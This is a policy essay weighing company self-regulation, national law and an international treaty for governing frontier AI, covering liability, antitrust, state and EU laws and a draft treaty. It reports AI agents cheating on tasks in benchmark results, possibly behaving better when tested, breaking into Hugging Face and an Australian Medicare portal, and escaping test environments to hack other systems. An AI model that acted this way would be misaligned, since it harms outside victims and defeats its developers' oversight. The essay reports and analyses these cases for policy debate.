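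Sacks does support some rules. In the same interview, he backed transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were independent of the AI companies. He also agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that developers should be liable for their models and might face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe ones. He is confident in existing pressures and also considers the danger low, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

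The same reasoning favours something like the Accord over waiting for an international agreement. A company can appoint an auditor this month, but an agreement with China may never come. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had rejected such cooperation, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. A developer would have no good excuse for putting off its own safety testing until the two governments agreed.

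Sacks is right that companies need nobody's permission for testing, security and audits. His argument is much weaker for a slowdown. He tells Anthropic and OpenAI to "agree" not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid that kind of agreement. Two companies would also not be enough. Google, Meta and xAI train advanced models too, and the White House thought them important enough to sign the Accord, although Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

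### How much a developer's own effort matters

If companies could do little to make their models behave better, relying on them would be pointless. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that suggest they can do a great deal. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they receive, across 25 test scenarios. The results for five of the models were:

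| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, GPT-6.2 Astra. If these rates held in ordinary use, a customer who gave each model 10,000 tasks would get about 6,280 cases of cheating from Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 80 from GPT-6.2 Astra. No treaty required OpenAI to get its rate so low, and all four developers work in the same country, so much of the difference must come from how each company builds its models.

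The differences between models may not come from how much care companies take. Two of the models come from Google, and the gap between them is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and the worst in the table, so Google's general attitude to safety can hardly explain it. Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and 3.8 is an earlier generation than 4, so size, cost or newer training methods may explain part of the spread. To measure the effect of safety effort, a researcher would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

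The tests also measure only one kind of misbehaviour, cheating. A model that rarely cheats on a task might still help someone plan an attack. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use. According to the product-safety argument, companies will fix faults like cheating because they harm paying customers. A public tracker adds to this pressure by letting buyers compare models. It is less clear whether we can learn anything from low cheating rates about harm to people who are not customers.

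### When outsiders bear the harm

OpenAI, whose model did best in Gray Swan's tests, was also responsible for some of the most prominent accidents of 2026. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The test results came months after these cases and covered a newer model, so the two don't contradict each other. But the cases show who can be harmed when a developer's controls fail.

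One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers around the world. An OpenAI model broke into its systems. A company in that position has to find out what the model accessed, repair the damage and reassure its users, even if it never bought anything from OpenAI.

Another was the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian officials had to deal with the breach, and the people Medicare covers had no say in whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough.

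Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These incidents weaken the claim that companies are well placed to manage risk because they know their own systems. That knowledge helps only if they notice the problem in time and tell the people it affects. Australia could not investigate one breach for about three months because it did not know about it. OpenAI did publish the cases, and other developers can learn from them. The Accord's first layer also commits companies to controls that stop models from breaking into computer systems, but nobody outside the companies can yet enforce that commitment.

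### What liability can and cannot bring home

Liability is supposed to protect the outsiders whom market pressure doesn't protect. If a developer has to compensate everyone it harms, those harms become a business cost, and the developer will prevent any that are cheaper to prevent than to pay for. The developer can also choose how to prevent them, which suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can write rules.

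The break-ins show how hard this is in practice. American computer-crime law lets a victim sue someone who intentionally enters a system without permission. If an AI agent breaks in against its developer's wishes, a court would have to decide whose intention counts. A victim could claim negligence instead, but American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and most losses from a break-in are purely financial.

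Europe has gone further by treating software as a product under *strict liability*. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. According to Constantin, Sacks recommends this approach. Yet the EU directive would do little for victims like these. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It mainly covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability under it, although victims may have claims under other laws.

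Legislators could close these gaps by drafting better laws, but a company still could not pay for the largest harms if they exceeded its assets. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm an accident would cause and A the company's assets. Society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)H. But the company can lose at most A, so when A is smaller than H, it minimises x + p(x)A instead.

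Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI accident would cause $1 trillion of harm and that the developer has $100 billion. A safeguard costing $2 billion would halve the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer, which can't lose more than it has, so liability would not make the safeguard worth buying. This gap widens as the possible harm grows, so liability works worst for the accidents that people fear most, and it could not be enforced at all after an accident that killed everyone.

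The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the danger while it still had the money. A break-in with minor effects, like the one in Australia, might qualify if the evidence showed that the same failure could have caused a disaster.

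American constitutional law would make this difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm. If a near miss caused $1 million of damage, punitive damages would usually stay below $10 million, which is trivial compared with the expected losses in the example above. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' precautions before anything went wrong, but only a legislature could require every developer to buy the insurance.

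## The case for national law and agreement among allied states

A legislature can require every developer to buy insurance, test its models, report accidents or wait before a release. Supporters of national law argue that this power covers most of what a company cannot do alone, and that governments can use it without waiting for a world agreement. The leading Western developers are nearly all American, and most have their headquarters in California. Developers elsewhere usually want American and European customers, so the governments of those markets can set conditions for them too. On this view, it usually takes only one state or a few allies to regulate everyone who matters.

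### Amodei's plan, level by level

Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that frontier developers had to slow down. AI had sharply sped up work on the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In his September essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

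The first of Amodei's three steps, *embedded evaluators*, needs only one company. These evaluators are outsiders from a body such as METR, which specialises in testing AI models, and Anthropic has promised them employee-like access. They check on the company's commitments, report incidents and help to assess how well the models are aligned. He compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

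Embedded evaluators see how a company trains and tests a model, while an ordinary outside tester may see only the finished product. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during evaluations. A check just before release could therefore have come too late. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and evaluators can vouch only for companies that give them access.

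The second step, common standards and limits on pace, is for the industry and democratic governments. In September, Amodei wanted companies to coordinate, with the government's help where necessary. In Amodei's November essay, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and most of the detail is about legislation. The third step, coordination with rival states, is global. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, so a country could legislate while its diplomats were still negotiating.

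### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The September version of the second step soon led to a lawsuit. On 12 September, the day the essay appeared, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly welcomed its proposals. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic and the other three companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would give subscribers less for their money. They will have to show that there was an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough by itself.

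A real agreement would carry more legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

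Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company can't count on that, and if it loses, it could have to pay three times the damages.

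Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that triggers the pauses. This is legally safer than a formal agreement between the companies, but one company's failed test still delays another's product.

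Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff could use all of them to prove an illegal agreement.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power for safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law allows more of this work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

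In practice, companies have been cautious about what they discuss with each other. Six large ones belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Its director testified that antitrust worries had made members careful even about discussing how to detect *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it.

### What government support would change

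Guidance is the mildest form of support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Guidance describes only how federal agencies will behave, so it would not have stopped the four chatbot users from suing.

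Congress could go further and protect some agreements by statute. In July, two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information or jointly delay a model to deal with six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, serious loss of human oversight, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would stay illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

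There is a precedent. In 2014, the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still had doubts, so Congress put the protection into law 20 months later.

An antitrust exemption for AI has met more resistance. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But in September, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

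A statute requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would avoid most of this argument because, Felstead writes, a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anybody. It would also bind developers that did not want to slow down, whereas an exemption only gives permission to those that do.

### The five principles

Amodei's November essay takes this route. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would require by law:

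1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It discloses serious incidents, and it gives sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, through a well-defined procedure.
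3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives them the kind of access that Anthropic has already promised.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A developer may have to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. *Pacing.* The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

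A company can at least begin to follow the first four principles alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, as Michael Parekh notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The theory of racing would predict that difference, because a company that waits alone loses time to every rival, while a general rule would make its domestic rivals wait too. A company cannot carry out the fifth principle alone, because no single company controls the pace of an industry.

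Amodei's main argument for compelling companies is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most others are careful. In June he had asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the limits on speed go well beyond that.

Congress may not act on any of this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Another professor, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions work far more slowly than AI advances, and the EU's experience supports his point.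 The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

### The laws that exist

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) describe the newer measures.

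| Law | Start | Main targets | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
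| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | large frontier developers | similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | for the largest models: test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |

The penalties differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict its access to the market. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

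The state laws deal mainly with the externality of very large accidents, by requiring developers to disclose information. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer must publish its plan for such risks but largely decides what the plan contains. Illinois's audits will let an outsider check whether a developer follows its plan.

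These laws do not always cover smaller harms to outsiders. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal had minor direct effects and injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a critical incident in California unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even then, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency office but not the Australian government.

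EU law covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious property damage and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and it requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. But it primarily protects people in the EU. An Australian agency would still depend on Australian law or on an agreement to share reports.

None of the four laws limits how fast a developer may advance. A company that speeds up leaves everyone else less time to prepare, and none of the laws penalizes it for doing so. Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would therefore be new.

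### Government review before release

The federal government has begun to review new models without a statute. A presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require a licence. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and kept the controls in place for 18 days. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. An October analysis in Lawfare concluded that these arrangements are a licensing system in practice.

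Review of this kind can prevent harm that would only be documented afterward under other laws, because the government can stop a model that helps people make weapons from reaching the public. But developers don't know what they have to do to pass. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Amodei's second principle would give the government more power than it has now, but would also require a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

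The voluntary framework also makes it hard for developers to give the government more than 30 days. Some might be willing to, according to Just Security, but each would fear falling behind its competitors, and antitrust law discourages them from agreeing on a longer period. The simplest way for a government to get 90 days would be to require it of every developer.

### How rules spread abroad

A large market can influence companies far outside it, as the EU did with lead-free solder. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*, and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions for it. The market has to be large, and its government has to be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules have to apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, following one standard everywhere has to be cheaper for a company than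 making separate versions.

AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer would do it twice to satisfy two regulators. If the EU requires certain tests or better protection against theft, the developer will probably do the work once, and customers everywhere will benefit. But filters and warning labels are much easier to vary by country. A company can also withhold a model from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to offer its new models for images and text in the EU. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

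Rules also spread when other legislatures copy them, as New York and Illinois did with California's. Even a law from a jurisdiction with a small market can serve as a model.

The effect is weakest for a model that a company uses only internally. The EU's rules mostly begin to apply when a developer puts a model on the European market, and they exempt research. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that got out of test environments, but some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). California partly addresses this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can do this because it has authority over companies that operate there, whether or not they sell anything. Amodei's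 first two principles would also apply before a company had a product to sell.

The Brussels effect also puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't need the European market. A Chinese company that gives its models away for anyone to download, for example, has few European sales to lose.

### Conflicting rules and departing companies

So far, American state laws on AI mostly add to each other without conflicting, although companies often complain that they can't obey a different law in every state. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

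Congress could prevent this with *preemption*, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still set stricter rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about frontier safety but sees room for uniform federal rules on matters such as deepfakes. A floor leaves companies with several sets of paperwork, but the revenue thresholds keep that burden off small developers.

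Allied countries can accept one another's checks, although none can override another's laws. American and European aviation authorities already do this for much of aircraft certification. A single audit of an AI developer could similarly meet the requirements of the US, the EU and the UK. They would first have to agree on what the audit should test.

The other objection is that developers may move their work from a strict country to a less strict one, a problem known as leakage. Moving the head office doesn't help a company that still wants to sell in the strict country, but moving a data centre is more useful, since engineers can train a model from thousands of miles away. A state can respond by regulating what its companies do abroad, as the United States does when it punishes American firms for bribing foreign officials. Common rules among allies would also leave developers fewer convenient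 places to move their work.

These replies don't work for developers in a rival state, because that state may advance while the careful countries wait. Amodei answers that the United States can regulate its own developers while holding China back through export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, better security and action against distillation. That would be enough if the American lead were longer than the necessary slowdown. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that this lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months down to 4 to 6 months.

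Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it probably requires international coordination. Amodei is more optimistic about how quickly researchers could use extra time. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but even that is longer than the lead over China. His domestic plan can provide that much time only if the restrictions on China lengthen the lead considerably or China slows down too.

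## The case for an international agreement

Supporters of an international agreement expect China to slow down only as part of a bargain in which the United States slows down too. They argue from three premises:

1. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, or used one to kill on a mass scale, the harm could reach everyone, whichever country the system came from.
2. Developers and governments in rival states press one another to hurry.
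3. No state can make another state's developers obey its laws.

Proponents of an international agreement conclude that the most serious parts of AI safety, above all controlling the pace of development, need an agreement between rivals. The argument doesn't apply to smaller problems, such as an agent that cheats on a customer's task, because the developer and its own government can deal with those.

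### Where opponents disagree

Sacks rejects the claim about worldwide harm, or at least thinks people exaggerate it. Others accept that AI could be dangerous but expect defences to keep up, as they have with most technologies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Software may become safe eventually, but before then AI could be able to attack important systems that nobody has secured.

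People disagree about whether competition between American and Chinese AI developers leaves the companies any choice about what to build. Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and suggests that this pressure may grow as AI improves.

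Amodei's plan for holding China back doesn't need China's consent, so he can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the time a country can gain without its rivals' agreement is too short.

### How much time safety needs

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, states this assumption explicitly. Lifland, who wrote the group's December 2026 reply to Amodei, thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires, so an agreement is probably necessary. He doesn't think a year or two is enough for researchers to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety research.

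People disagree about whether an international agreement is needed mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. A country with a modest lead and effective chip controls might manage alone if alignment research needs one extra year, but almost certainly not if it needs ten. Nobody knows how long the research will take, so a government has to decide whether it would rather risk running out of time alone or seeking an agreement it didn't need.

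Lifland sets out what the group would do, in order of preference:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of either *Plan A* or *Plan S*.
3. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race whatever happens, adopt *Plan B*: resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

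Amodei, by contrast, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. His main plan, to slow down at home while holding China back, resembles Plan B, which the AI Futures Project would follow only after diplomacy had failed.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI continues to improve, reaching the level of top human experts about five years into the deal. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

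Under Plan S, which is simpler, developers stop training more capable AI for years or decades, until there is strong agreement that continuing is safe. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that this might be better than Plan A. Lifland prefers Plan A because he thinks any deal has a 35 to 40% chance of collapsing or losing much of its force within five years. If a deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would at least have produced three years of safety research with steadily better AI. Supporters of Plan S answer that Plan A requires governments to keep making fine judgements about which systems are safe, and that one bad judgement could be fatal.

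### A draft agreement

The version of Plan S that Lifland links to is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It has fifteen articles and borrows heavily from arms control. An earlier proposal by others, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

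Any state could join the agreement, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and can later admit others. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

The central promise is not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers use in training:

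| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer opens its code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are strict. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft bans training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would have been illegal under the draft.

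Owners would also have to use a declared and monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer with a small unmonitored group of chips would find it very hard to train a banned model.

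Better algorithms could make these limits ineffective. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without needing permission. The draft therefore also bans or controls research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that makes AI chips more efficient. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

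The agreement would treat states that stay out harshly, because a deal between only the United States and China would leave the next-closest developer free to catch up, probably within a couple of years. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to treat these actions as aggression. Members could take the same measures against a member that cheated.

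Under the draft agreement, a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to disable or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. This requirement goes further than the treaties the draft copies. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and the draft is meant to prevent a repeat.

One part of the draft already looks out of date. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments would have to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, limiting training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. AI is already sharply speeding up AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably need strong rules on use as well as training.

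### What the employees asked for

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. They want the US government to support an international effort to create technical tools and governance for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. The effort would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

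They asked for the option to buy time so that companies and governments could deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They did not yet ask the government to slow anything down, and they did not propose a treaty, name China or suggest a limit on training.

This modesty helps explain who signed, since someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today can still want the tools to exist. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day after publication, including senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI similarly responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

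The statement is good evidence that many insiders, including people who help set the pace, accept the premise about competition. It is weaker evidence for a treaty, because supporters of Plan A, Plan S and Amodei's domestic plan could all have signed it.

### What needs a treaty and what needs only a forum

Governments can do a good deal together without a treaty. Ho and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, list eight functions that international institutions could perform. We can sort these by whether a state would gain from breaking its promise. If it wouldn't, a forum where governments meet, share information and perhaps pool money should be enough.

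| Function | What is likely to be enough |
|---|---|
| Support safety research | a forum with shared funding |
| Build consensus on benefits and risks | a forum |
| Develop frontier AI together | a funding agreement, or a treaty if rivals share control |
| Give more countries access to AI | a funding agreement |
| Set safety standards | a forum |
| Help countries apply the standards | a forum with shared funding |
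| Monitor compliance | a forum for reviewing one another's laws, a treaty for inspections |
| Control chips and other inputs | coordinated national laws among allies, a treaty between rivals |

Ho and colleagues group the functions into four possible institutions. A commission of experts would assess the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check whether they do. A third body would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

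Whether monitoring needs a treaty depends on what it involves. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, is not based on a treaty, yet it reviews countries' laws and many non-member states adopt its standards. But a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres under an informal understanding. The need for a treaty also varies with chip controls. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China without one because they are limiting China's supply rather than their own.

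Ho and colleagues think monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are also the only two functions that would clearly help manage rivalry between states. The other six might make AI safer or more widely useful, but would do little to stop a race. A forum could still prepare the way for a treaty, because governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept limits on their own developers.

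A club of allied countries can act faster than a wider group, and Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks may call for one. But they warn that other countries may be harder to bring in later. An agreement with China, for example, may be harder to reach if allies write all the rules first.

### Whether rivals would keep their word

The most common objection is that an authoritarian rival would sign the agreement and then cheat, so careful countries would lose their lead and a less careful government would get superintelligence first. Ho and colleagues expect fear of secret cheating to keep some states from joining. Others would worry about inspectors stealing their secrets. Governments have tried and failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

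Supporters reply that each side would gain from keeping the agreement, so it would not rest on trust. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead. A government that secretly builds superintelligence also endangers itself if the system is likely to escape its makers' control.

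The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose a government assigns invented values of 10 to winning the race and keeping control of the AI, −100 to losing control of it, and 0 to keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of losing control, racing in secret has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. A government that believes p is 2% would expect to gain 7.8 by cheating, while one that believes p is 10% would expect to lose 1. An agreement becomes much easier to keep once leaders on both sides take the danger seriously.

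Even then, a government that expects its rival to cheat may race as well, because keeping its promise would no longer protect it from disaster. Each side would need to see that the other was complying. The draft is weak on this point because surprise inspections require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent monitoring of declared chips, whistleblowers and each country's intelligence services.

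Political support for an agreement is uncertain. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. By September 2026, catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But within weeks, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that Amodei makes cooperation harder by calling China a "grave danger" while hoping it will negotiate. The letter cited a study which found that such language makes the public less willing to cooperate with an adversary, though leaders may react differently.

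### Delayed benefits

A slowdown could also harm people by delaying medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because an agreement delayed advanced AI by a decade.

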